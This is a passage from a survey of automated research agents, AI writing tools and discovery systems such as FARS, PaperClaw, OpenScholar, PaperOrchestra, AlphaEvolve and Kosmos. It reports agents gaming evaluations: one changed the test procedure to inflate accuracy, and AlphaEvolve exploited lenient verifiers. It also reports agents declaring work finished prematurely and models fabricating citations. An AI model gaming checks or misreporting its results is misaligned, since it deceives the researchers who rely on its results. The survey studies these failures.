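The results were less impressive when the system worked on a training program for mathematical reasoning. Accuracy on held-out test problems rose from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, but most of the gain came from combining already published techniques. The Agentic Scientist has no equivalent of its predecessor's novelty filter at this stage. Its only explicit literature search happens when it writes the paper, although the agents often search the web on their own.

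The same task exposed a gap in the rubrics. In two of three runs with Pi, the agent changed how the program answered test questions, for example by sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. This raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. The goal was a better training method, but neither the task description nor the rubrics required the evaluation to stay fixed. Neither gate caught the change, and the researchers found it only when they inspected the programs by hand. Codex, by contrast, followed the instructions so strictly that it never adjusted the settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its results.

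The researchers also varied the number of workers and removed the shared memory. Two workers matched the best score of a single worker in less than half the time, but four brought no clear further benefit. Shared memory made the search faster but did not significantly change the final scores. These experiments kept the contract and the two gates in place, so it is hard to tell how much those contribute.

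### Other ways to choose and stop experiments

Agent Laboratory, which Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues presented in 2025, has a simpler structure. Lange and colleagues describe it as a system that connects literature analysis, experimentation and report writing, and lets people give feedback. A person who watches the experiments can notice that the agent is fiddling with settings and redirect it. Systems that run unattended need another way to catch and correct this.

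*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fully Automated Research System that takes research from ideas through planning and experiments to a paper without human intervention. The developers gave it nine broad topics and let it go beyond them. One agent searches the literature and writes proposals, another argues against weak directions, and a third accepts, returns or rejects each proposal. After repeated rejections, the system takes the best available draft to avoid revising forever, so a weak idea can still get through.

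On long tasks, coding agents tend to try to do everything at once and to declare the work finished after a shallow attempt. To address this, FARS's planning stage turns each proposal into a fixed sequence of small steps. The system sets up the software, runs the baselines, runs the main experiments, checks whether the method worked and only then does further analysis. The agent receives one step at a time, and a second agent reviews its plan for that step before it may proceed.

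The check in the middle is the main protection against endless tuning. If the new schedule doesn't beat the baseline, FARS can write a paper about the negative result rather than try another 50 schedules, which removes much of the pressure to find an improvement. But the analysis experiments run only after a success, so a paper about a failure may include little evidence of why the method failed.

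The first public run began on February 12, 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of how people can oversee such systems. It lasted 417 hours and produced 166 papers, 94 outside the nine starting topics. Tang and colleagues put the total cost, including the use of a 160-GPU cluster, at about $186,000, or about $1,120 per paper.

PaperClaw limits the search by fixing the target in advance. *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system writes down its intended main result before any experiment, including the baselines, data set, main measure and target outcome. It then breaks the idea into hypotheses, each with the smallest experiment that could settle it and a threshold that the agent may not loosen later. For example, if the target is a 0.5-point gain on one data set, the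 agent can't quietly switch to another where it gained 0.6.

PaperClaw keeps its hypotheses in a map and adds new ones only on the basis of experimental results. For the schedule project, the map might begin with "a longer warm-up helps" and "the bump helps". If experiments support the first, PaperClaw can add at most two follow-up hypotheses, for example that the effect also appears in a larger network. If an experiment refutes the second, that branch ends. After each round, the system checks whether it has enough evidence for a paper and stops if it does.

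PaperClaw may test many hypotheses before it stops, and it then builds the paper from the strongest supported ones. Suppose it tests ten false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing its threshold by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Fixing each threshold in advance doesn't solve this problem unless the paper also reports the hypotheses that failed.

The published evidence doesn't show whether the design helps. Ye and colleagues had a language model grade example papers from several systems, and PaperClaw scored highest, at 7.0 out of 10. But that score was for work done with human guidance, and the papers were on different topics. For a fully autonomous paper, their results table gives 6.5 and their text gives 7.0. Another autonomous draft, which had no measured results, scored 3.0.

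A cheaper way to avoid pointless experiments is to try a small version first. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built a system that keeps a library of lessons from its earlier experiments. Each lesson records the conditions, the finding and what it implies for later decisions, together with the original record. When the agent considers a new direction $d$ in round $t$, it retrieves the relevant lessons $\mathcal{R}_t(d)$ and judges whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it runs a small pilot experiment aimed at the missing information and adds the new lessons $\Delta\mathcal{E}^p_t(d)$. The evidence for the decision is therefore

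$$
\mathcal{D}_t(d)=
\begin{cases}
\mathcal{R}_t(d) & \text{if the earlier lessons are sufficient,}\\
\mathcal{R}_t(d)\cup\Delta\mathcal{E}^p_t(d) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The agent then runs the full experiment, revises the direction, or drops it. The library starts empty for each research task, so its lessons come only from that task.

A pilot can save compute even if it stops few directions. If a pilot uses compute $c$ and the full experiment uses $F$, the pilot saves compute on average when it stops more than a share $c/F$ of the directions. In the schedule project, the full experiment takes nine runs. A pilot with two runs of a quarter of the usual length uses as much compute as half a run, so it saves compute if it stops more than one direction in 18. This calculation ignores good ideas that the pilot wrongly rejects, and the long warm-up could easily be one of them. A warm-up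 of fixed length takes up four times as large a share of a quarter-length run, which might make it look harmful when it would help in full training.

Wei and colleagues tested their system on ARC-Bench, a set of 25 machine learning topics. A language model grades the code, its execution and the analysis of the results, with the analysis counting for half of the score. Their system scored 0.674, compared with 0.596 for AutoResearchClaw, the strongest competitor, and 0.419 for the template-free AI Scientist. About nine tenths of the lead over AutoResearchClaw came from better analysis, while its code scored slightly lower than AutoResearchClaw's. The system also used 11.4% fewer tokens than AutoResearchClaw, but tokens measure language model use, not processor time, so this figure alone doesn't show how much experimental computing the pilots saved.

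## Writing tools that ground their text in citations

A citation-grounded writing tool has to relate someone else's results to published work, so many of the errors it can make involve references. It doesn't choose experiments or decide when to stop them.

A citation must meet three requirements: the cited work exists, its details (authors, title, year and so on) are right, and it supports the sentence that cites it. Often a paper is real and its details are correct, but it doesn't support the sentence. Suppose a tool writes for the schedule project that "a longer warm-up makes image classifiers more accurate" and cites a real conference paper on warm restarts, with the correct authors, title and year. A warm restart raises the learning rate again in the middle of training, and the paper's experiments never varied the warm-up at the start. The paper would be a good reference for the mid-training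 increase, but it is no evidence for the claim about warm-up. A reader who follows the link may well miss this, because the paper is real and has "warm" in its title.

A program can use a database to check that a cited paper exists and that its details are correct. To check whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it, a person or a language model has to find the relevant passage and compare the two. Often the support is only partial. For example, a paper that tested long warm-ups only on language models would give a little support to a broader claim about them.

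### OpenScholar

A language model without search produces references from its weights alone, and it can invent a plausible title as easily as it can recall a real one. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this problem by first fetching relevant documents, which the model then bases its text on. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for questions about the scientific literature, developed at the University of Washington and Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. In February 2026, Ai2 announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that the journal Nature had accepted the work.

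OpenScholar starts from a store of 45 million open-access papers from before November 2024. It splits their text into 250-word blocks and adds the paper's title to each, producing 234 million passages. A neural network then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects.

When someone asks a question, such as whether a longer warm-up helps image classifiers, the same network turns it into an embedding, and the system fetches the 100 passages with the closest embeddings. It also retrieves the ten most cited papers that Semantic Scholar finds for each of several keywords, and ten results from a web search of academic sites.

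Comparing embeddings is fast but imprecise, because the network processes the question and the passages separately. A passage on warm restarts could have an embedding close to that of a question about warm-up just because they share vocabulary. A second network, the reranker, processes the question together with one passage at a time and scores the passage's relevance. This would be far too slow for the whole store but is feasible for a few hundred candidates. Asai and colleagues trained the reranker on passages that a language model had graded from 1 to 5, leaving out the ambiguous 3s.

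The final ranking allows at most three passages per paper and gives some weight to each paper's citation count. This weighting helps keep out obscure, poor-quality papers but also puts new papers at a disadvantage, and the keyword search has the same bias.

A language model then writes the answer from the best passages. In symbols, the process so far is

$$
y, C = G(x, R(x, D)),
$$

where $x$ is the question, $D$ the store, $R$ the retrieval with reranking and $G$ the language model. The outputs are the answer $y$ and its citations $C$. Each citation points to a particular passage, so anyone who wants to check support has 250 words to read instead of a whole paper.

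The next step is self-feedback, in which the model writes up to three comments on its draft, such as "the answer covers only small networks". If a comment is about missing material, the system searches again before the model revises the text. After the last revision, the system checks the citations. Asai and colleagues also used this process to generate training data for OpenScholar-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The rest of the system also works with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

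To test OpenScholar, the team built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 questions from experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. It includes 208 long answers by doctoral students and postdocs, who spent about an hour on each. OpenScholar-8B beat GPT-4o by 5% on correctness and PaperQA2, another literature system, by 7%. OpenScholar-8B's citations were about as accurate as the experts'. GPT-4o on its own invented citations in 78% to 90% of cases.

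Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with 108 of the expert-written ones. They preferred OpenScholar-8B's answers to the experts' 51% of the time, compared with 70% for OpenScholar running on GPT-4o and 32% for GPT-4o alone. The scientists judged whole answers, and Asai and colleagues attribute the wins largely to better coverage and organization, so the 70% doesn't show that the system cited more accurately than the experts did.

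The comparison also uses an old model, GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, and the version that invented most of its citations could not search. The rate should be far below 78% for a current product that searches the web. Ai2 has moved on to newer tools, including DR Tulu, which searches in several steps and writes longer reports.

### Citation errors in newer systems

Systems that search the web still invent sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to research questions. When an address didn't open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An address that fails both checks probably never existed, and by this measure the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses.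 Some of those may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But there were only two such agents, and their rates differed widely. Google's invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, which is below the average for models with ordinary search. Google's agent has more effect on the combined figure because it cited 113 addresses per question, compared with 41 for OpenAI's. A typical Google report therefore contained about 15 invented addresses. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates could be quite different.

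Dead web addresses, at least, are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests addresses, and the share of dead addresses in the final answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept producing addresses that had already failed.

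Checking that a link works is also a weak test of a citation. In a larger test by the same team, 18% of GPT-5.1's citations linked to the discussion site Reddit. A model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a working one to a page that has little to do with the sentence.

Details go wrong much more often. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and lead author of 931 papers. They asked for each reference in BibTeX, the format that LaTeX uses for reference lists. All three models could search the web. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. The results depended heavily on how well known the paper was:

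| Papers | Fields correct | References correct in every field (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

This is a problem for machine learning, where related-work sections consist largely of recent papers. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026, probably because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers.

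Still, most references with errors are not invented. Of all the fields, 10.1% were missing and only 1.8% were made up, and a missing issue number does little harm. But the test was lenient about authors because it compared only the first surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames to match, the share of correct author fields fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. The most serious errors are those where author, title and venue are all wrong, because the reference then points to a different paper.

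The obvious remedy is to have a program fetch the record from a library database instead of having the model write it. When the models revised their references using such records, the share of references with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. This probably overstates the gain a little, because the same program had supplied many of the records in the answer key.

There is less recent evidence on whether cited sources support the claims attached to them. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes an agent built on a four-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a personal device. Even in the best setting, an automated judge found that the cited source supported only about 58% of the claims. This result is weak evidence about the leading tools, which use far larger models. In the same setting, the agent found only about 40% of the papers it should have cited, so the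 support rate alone doesn't show how complete the search was.

In deep research tools, the agent that writes the report may never see the sources. In the tool examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), the writing agent works from a plan, a list of verified web addresses and one-page notes by several research agents. Each note numbers its references separately, so "source 3" can mean a different paper in every note. A citation can fail to support its sentence because a research agent misread the paper or because the writing agent picked the wrong number. The study's human annotators compare each sentence with the notes, so catching a mistake that was already in a note requires a separate check against the cited paper.

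### PaperOrchestra's five steps

OpenScholar receives a question. PaperOrchestra, the Google system that turns a summary of an idea and a log of finished experiments into a paper, has to work out for itself what to look up. It does this in five steps:

1. An outline agent plans the figures, the sections and the literature search, and notes which baselines, data sets and measures will need a citation.
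2. A plotting agent draws the figures. A second model criticizes each image, and the agent redraws it.
3. At the same time, a literature agent searches the web for candidate papers, checks that each one exists, and writes the introduction and the related-work section.
4. A writing agent copies the numbers from the log into tables and writes everything else, from the abstract to the conclusion.
5. A refinement agent revises the paper in response to a simulated peer review. It keeps a revision if the score rises, or if the score ties and the ratings for separate qualities don't fall on balance. Otherwise it restores the previous version and stops.

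The whole process takes 60 to 70 calls to language models and about 40 minutes.

The existence check in the third step uses Semantic Scholar. The software looks up each candidate's title and accepts the closest record if the similarity score is above 70 out of 100. The score depends on how many character insertions, deletions or replacements it takes to turn one title into the other, with a bonus if the year matches. The record must also include an abstract, and in the tests the paper had to be older than the conference deadline. The software builds the reference list from these records, so the model doesn't have to write the details itself.

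A threshold of 70 is loose enough to match titles with opposite meanings. The invented titles "A Longer Warm-up Helps Image Classifiers" and "A Longer Warm-up Hurts Image Classifiers" differ in three of their 40 characters, which gives a similarity of 92.5. If the web search returned the first title and only the second existed, the software would accept the match. The damage would be limited because the writing agent would then receive the real paper's abstract.

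This check doesn't test whether a cited paper supports the claim it is cited for. The agent that writes the introduction sees abstracts rather than full papers. Its instructions allow it to cite only verified papers and require it to use at least 90% of them. The 90% requirement prevents thin reference lists, but it also pushes the agent to cite papers it should leave out.

The refinement step appears to help a great deal. When AI judges compared papers before and after refinement, they preferred the refined version about 80% of the time and never preferred the earlier one. Since the system runs no new experiments, the improvement must come from presentation.

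### The test on 200 conference papers

Song and colleagues built a benchmark, PaperWritingBench, from 100 papers accepted at ICLR 2025 and 100 accepted at CVPR 2025, a large computer vision conference. They did not have the researchers' notes, so a language model reconstructed an idea summary and an experimental log from each published paper, removing the names and all citations. They then compared the papers PaperOrchestra wrote from these materials with those produced by the writing part of AI Scientist-v2 (the template-free version of The AI Scientist) and by a single request to a language model. All three methods used Gemini 3.1 Pro for the writing.

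The original papers provide a yardstick for the references. Let $o$ be the number of references in the original, $g$ the number in the generated paper and $m$ the number that appear in both. Precision $P$ is the share of the generated references that match, and recall $R$ is the share of the original references that the tool found. F1 combines the two:

$$
P = \frac{m}{g}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{o}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{g+o}.
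$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If a tool should cite 59 papers and cites only one of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% but its F1 is only 3.3%.

On the ICLR papers, the originals had 59.2 references on average. A language model had sorted these into 13.7 that the paper needed to cite, such as baselines and data sets, and 45.5 that provided useful background. PaperOrchestra found 54.5% of the necessary ones and 16.4% of the others, so the number of matches was about 0.545 × 13.7 + 0.164 × 45.5, or 14.9. It cited 45.7 papers in total. Its precision was therefore 14.9/45.7, or 33%, its recall was 14.9/59.2, or 25%, and its F1 was 2 × 14.9/(45.7 + 59.2), or 28%. The same calculation for its competitors gives:

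| System | References | Also in the original | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperOrchestra | 45.7 | 14.9 | 33% | 25% | 28% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 13.7 | 6.0 | 44% | 10% | 16% |
| Single request | 9.8 | 8.0 | 82% | 14% | 23% |

These F1 values are within a percentage point of the published ones, which presumably average the scores of individual papers.

PaperOrchestra's reference lists are close to normal length, and AI Scientist-v2's are much too short. PaperOrchestra's advantage over the single request is less impressive. It cited 36 more papers than the single request, but only about seven of those were in the original paper. It found 7.4 of the necessary references on average, and the single request found 6.6. Song and colleagues reasonably conclude that their system explores the wider literature, but roughly 31 of its 46 references were not in the original paper.

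Those 31 aren't necessarily mistakes, because two good related-work sections on the same method can cite quite different papers. A match isn't necessarily a success either, since the tool could have attached the right paper to the wrong sentence. Precision and recall measure how much the two citation lists overlap, not whether each paper supports the sentence that cites it.

Song and colleagues recruited 11 AI researchers to judge the text itself in 180 blind comparisons covering 40 of the papers. PaperOrchestra's win rate exceeded its AI competitors' by 50 to 68 percentage points on the literature review and by 14 to 38 points on the overall quality of the paper. When the researchers compared its literature reviews with those in the original human-written papers, they preferred the originals 57% of the time and favored PaperOrchestra or called a tie in the other 43%.

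AI judges were more favorable to PaperOrchestra. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written PaperOrchestra's literature reviews, gave them a slightly higher average score than those of the original ICLR papers, 76.2 against 75.2 out of 100. Its judgments of literature reviews had almost no correlation with those of the human researchers (0.09), and GPT-5's correlation was only 0.28. The correlations were higher for overall quality, at 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.65 for GPT-5. Song and colleagues found that the AI judges favored tidy structure, such as an explicit sequence of problem, gap and solution, while the researchers cared more about dense facts and a natural flow.

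The benchmark also makes the writing easier than it would be in practice. A log from a published paper contains the results that the authors chose to report, without the crashed runs and contradictory numbers of a real project. It can also contain interpretation, such as one log's explanation of why a method for finding objects in video did badly on one test set. In the schedule project, the researcher would have to supply such an explanation, or the tool would have to work it out from the table.

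### Interactive editors

Some researchers would rather have help with particular sentences than receive a finished draft after 40 minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (January 2026) presented a free online LaTeX editor for this purpose, with GPT-5.2 built in. The model had the whole project as context, including the equations and references. It could revise a paragraph, search for related papers, turn a photographed equation into LaTeX and edit the document directly. Several co-authors could work on the text at once.

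In an editor like this, the user has to check whether a cited paper supports the text. A researcher who knows the paper on warm restarts would notice the misplaced citation immediately, but someone who accepts every suggestion would miss it.

Prism began purely as a writing tool, but a later version could also run code, analyze data and generate figures inside the editor, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation*. After that, how to classify it depended on the task, as with Spark-to-Paper.

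OpenAI moved Prism and its team to Codex as part of a plan to combine several apps into one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. Prism will close on January 1, 2027, less than a year after its launch, as the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported in November in *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026). OpenAI will then delete the data, so researchers have until the end of December to export their projects. There is a guide for moving to Codex.

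Lattice, another LaTeX editor, runs on Macs and connects to the user's existing coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. It shows the agent's edits as marked changes that the user can undo (*A workspace for your research*). Users can add a paper by its title or its DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. Using a DOI largely ensures that the cited paper exists and that its bibliographic details are right, provided the editor retrieves the record correctly.

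### When the experimental log is wrong

Better citations cannot correct a wrong result. If the typo had cut the baseline's training short, PaperOrchestra would copy the 91.2% from the log into its table, report a gain of 0.6 points and cite some 46 references. Even if every reference met all three demands, the paper's main claim could still be false.

In the tests of PaperOrchestra, the model was instructed to treat the supplied material as its only source of truth and not to use outside facts. That was sensible for a benchmark made from published papers, which the model might otherwise have reproduced from memory. But it also prevents the model from catching the error as an experienced colleague might, by remembering that this classifier usually scores higher with the ordinary schedule. A tool that already searches the literature could in principle make the same comparison, although it would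 often need the full papers, because abstracts rarely report how long each baseline trained. Linking every number to its result file wouldn't reveal the typo.

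## Autonomous discovery systems and the checks that steer them

An autonomous discovery system doesn't have to produce a paper defending its result, and may return only twenty lines of code. But someone has to define success precisely before the search starts. A reviewer might point out that a manuscript's baseline looks weak, but a scoring program won't, so any flaw in the program affects the result. The value of a discovery therefore depends heavily on the kind of check used.

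### Program search against a verifier

The best-known system for program search is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function $h$ (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). This function runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better.

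AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop. It takes a parent program and a few others from a database of earlier attempts and gives them, with their scores, to a language model, which proposes changes to the parent's code. The software applies the changes, runs $h$ on the new program and stores it with its score. Candidates can first go through tests that need little computing, so that only promising ones reach the heavier tests, which may take around 100 hours of computing each. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, but that part of the check is only as reliable as the model's grading.

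In an invented example, the task is to choose as many whole numbers as possible from 1 to 20 so that no two pairs have the same difference. The score is how many numbers are chosen, or zero if a difference repeats.

| Round | What the program does | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Lists powers of two | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 5 |
| 1 | Lists squares | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Adds the last two numbers to get the next | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 | 0 |
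| 3 | Goes up from 1 and adds every number that repeats no difference | 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 | 5 |
| 4 | Does the same in thousands of random orders and returns the best set | 1, 2, 5, 11, 13, 18 | 6 |

Six is the maximum, because seven numbers would need a range up to at least 26. The program from round 3 only ties with the starting program, but round 4 builds on it, so it helps to keep more than the single best program. Unlike the earlier programs, the last one searches for a set instead of writing one down. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve this way in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). One slow call to a language model produces a search program, which can then try millions of candidates within a time limit of, say, 100 seconds.

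AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can confirm the new method by working through the algebra, without knowing how the search found it.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the remaining eight. Some of the matched solutions may be impossible to improve. Preparing a problem took a few hours at most on average, and beating the published bound on one of the easier problems cost only a few dollars in language model use.

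The same method works for engineering problems with a measurable goal. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. It also improved a neural network for planning electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the network finds a workable solution from 14% to more than 88%.

### Scores that rise without progress

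Suppose the evaluation function in the example checks the range and the differences but not whether the numbers are whole. A program could then return 1, 1.5, 3, 5.5, 8.5, 12, 17 and 18. No difference repeats, so the score is 8, although the true maximum is 6. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, calls this "Meaningless Progress". It gives a similar example, in which a program gets an undeserved high score by returning an unexpected type of data.

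Georgiev and colleagues ran into the problem too. Some of their tasks required a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can only test finitely many points, and a function can dip below zero between them. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote in *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding such exploits, including degenerate solutions and ways to take advantage of scoring that was too forgiving of approximate answers. For example, if a verifier treats two distances as equal when they differ by less than a millionth, a program can put all the points within a millionth of each other, and every distance will count as equal.

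A correct verifier can also guide the search badly. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs is a valid score, but it doesn't distinguish an arrangement that almost works from one that is far off. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better because it rewarded small improvements.

In machine learning, luck can raise the score too, as with the 200 schedules tried overnight. Karpathy's autoresearch keeps building on its apparent successes: a coding agent edits the training script, trains a model for a few minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. At its usual pace, it runs 96 experiments in an eight-hour night. Suppose that none of the 96 changes has any effect and that the system keeps every change that beats the best score so far. Counting the starting score, there are 97 independent draws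 from the same distribution, and the $k$-th has a chance of $1/k$ of being the highest so far. The expected number of new records is

$$
\sum_{k=2}^{97}\frac{1}{k}\approx 4.2.
$$

The researcher would wake up to about four improvements, none of them real.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The resulting programs beat the starting design, but by less on the test measures than during the search. The gap could come from luck, overfitting to the data used in the search, or both. The team also found that building a good environment for the search took a lot of work, so some of the human effort had moved from designing probes to designing the check that steered the search.

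People also influence the search through the hints they give. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite space that contains, for every point of the space, a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. In a plane with $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only about $q \log q$ points. After the four mathematicians told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, without saying how, it soon began to find sets that omitted on the order of $q^{3/2}$ points and eventually matched the known result. They say that subject experts always got much better results from the system than other users did. They consider it good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

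### From a high score to a proof

Scores on many examples don't prove a general rule. In the three-dimensional case of a related problem, about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for every prime number the researchers tested. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then derived a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four and five dimensions, the mathematicians had to check Deep Think's proofs by hand.

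By autumn 2026, AI systems could take far harder problems to a machine-checked proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents running an internal OpenAI model worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In 88 hours, the agents proved that the three-dimensional equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, but nobody had to read them all to trust the result, because Lean had checked the proof. Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, so mathematicians still have to compare the two. The comparison matters here because the famous prize problem about these equations has several versions, and the proof covers only those with an outside force. OpenAI later said that the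 same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems.

### Kosmos and findings in data

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, works on questions that no proof checker can settle, such as what a pattern in measurements of mouse brains means. A scientist provides a data set and a broad research objective, and the system runs for up to 12 hours.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a system that works in cycles of up to ten tasks each. Some agents write and run analysis code, while others search the literature. The system adds a summary of each outcome to a "world model", which here means a structured, shared record of the findings so far, and uses it to choose the next cycle's tasks. An average run involves 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, with 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. That would be too much to pass in full from one agent to the next, so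 the agents share their findings through the record.

At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a publication or a notebook (a file with the code and results of an analysis).

To find out how accurate the reports are, the developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to test them. The experts ran their own analyses or searched the literature, without access to the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages imply these counts:

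| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpretation that combines the two) | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

On average, about seven of the 34 statements tested in each report were wrong, even though every statement had a source. The synthesis figure is the most worrying, because a scientist would use Kosmos mainly to learn what the data mean. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 19 statements and has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 77%.

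A well-sourced report can still go wrong at this point. Suppose Kosmos receives the logs of 5,000 old training runs. It reports that runs with a longer warm-up were more accurate, citing a correct analysis, and that warm-up makes training more stable, citing a paper that found this. It then concludes that a longer warm-up improves accuracy by making training more stable. But people may have used long warm-ups mostly for larger networks, which would have been more accurate anyway. The conclusion could then be false even though both links work and both sources are sound.

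In one of its best demonstrations, Kosmos received unpublished data on the brains of mice that researchers had cooled by activating certain neurons. Like the researchers, it found that the main change was in the metabolism of nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA), and its estimates for the 15 most important substances were almost identical to theirs. Kosmos also tried to rule out that the cells were making new nucleotides from scratch. But as Mitchener and colleagues point out, settling that question requires measurements of how fast the substances form, and the data contained only their amounts.

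The experts didn't see the cited sources, so the 79.4% measures whether the statements were true, not whether the citations supported them. Even a false statement could have repeated its source accurately. Attaching a source to every statement makes errors easier to trace, but someone still has to check the reasoning that leads from the sources to the conclusion.

The audit also did not assess whether the findings mattered. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warned in the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, that the system often pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results, especially in longer runs. They often run it several times on the same objective to see different lines of research. Repeated runs are affordable at the launch price of $200 each, but they make chance findings more likely.

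The same caution applies to the estimate that one run does about six months of a scientist's work, which is the average answer of seven scientists who had used the system. The developers also calculated a figure of 4.1 months. They allowed 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses, which comes to about 707 hours, and assumed 174 working hours a month. This total includes papers and analyses that led nowhere. As better evidence, Kosmos reproduced, in single runs, three findings that human scientists had already made. The original work had taken about four months in each case, although in one case the language models behind Kosmos may have seen the earlier paper in training.

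### Hypotheses for scientists to test

A scientist gives Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, a research goal, and the system returns hypotheses and plans for testing them. People run the experiments. Because the system produces no new evidence by itself, it meets the definition of a discovery system only when combined with a laboratory.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system of agents with separate roles. One proposes hypotheses from the literature, another criticizes them, and a third runs a tournament that compares pairs of hypotheses through simulated debates. Others group similar hypotheses, combine and refine the leading ones, and pass on lessons from the debates.

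The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. In its usual form, the expected chance that hypothesis $A$ beats hypothesis $B$ is

$$
P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},
$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. A lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of about 76%. In Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the ratings rose with computing time across 203 research goals and showed no sign of levelling off. But language models judge the debates, so the increase mainly shows that later hypotheses persuade such judges more often. A hypothesis can win every debate and fail in the first test tube.

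Human experts were less clearly impressed by Co-Scientist. On 11 research goals, they ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three language models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was close to the 2.5 average for all four systems. The experts gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation was small.

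Cancer specialists reviewed the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions for reusing existing drugs against acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five to test in the laboratory. Three inhibited the cancer cells. The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and experts picked three of its suggestions. One, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

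The numbers for KIRA6 show how much depends on the choice of test. A lower dose for half the maximum effect means a more potent drug:

| Cells | Dose for half the maximum effect (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
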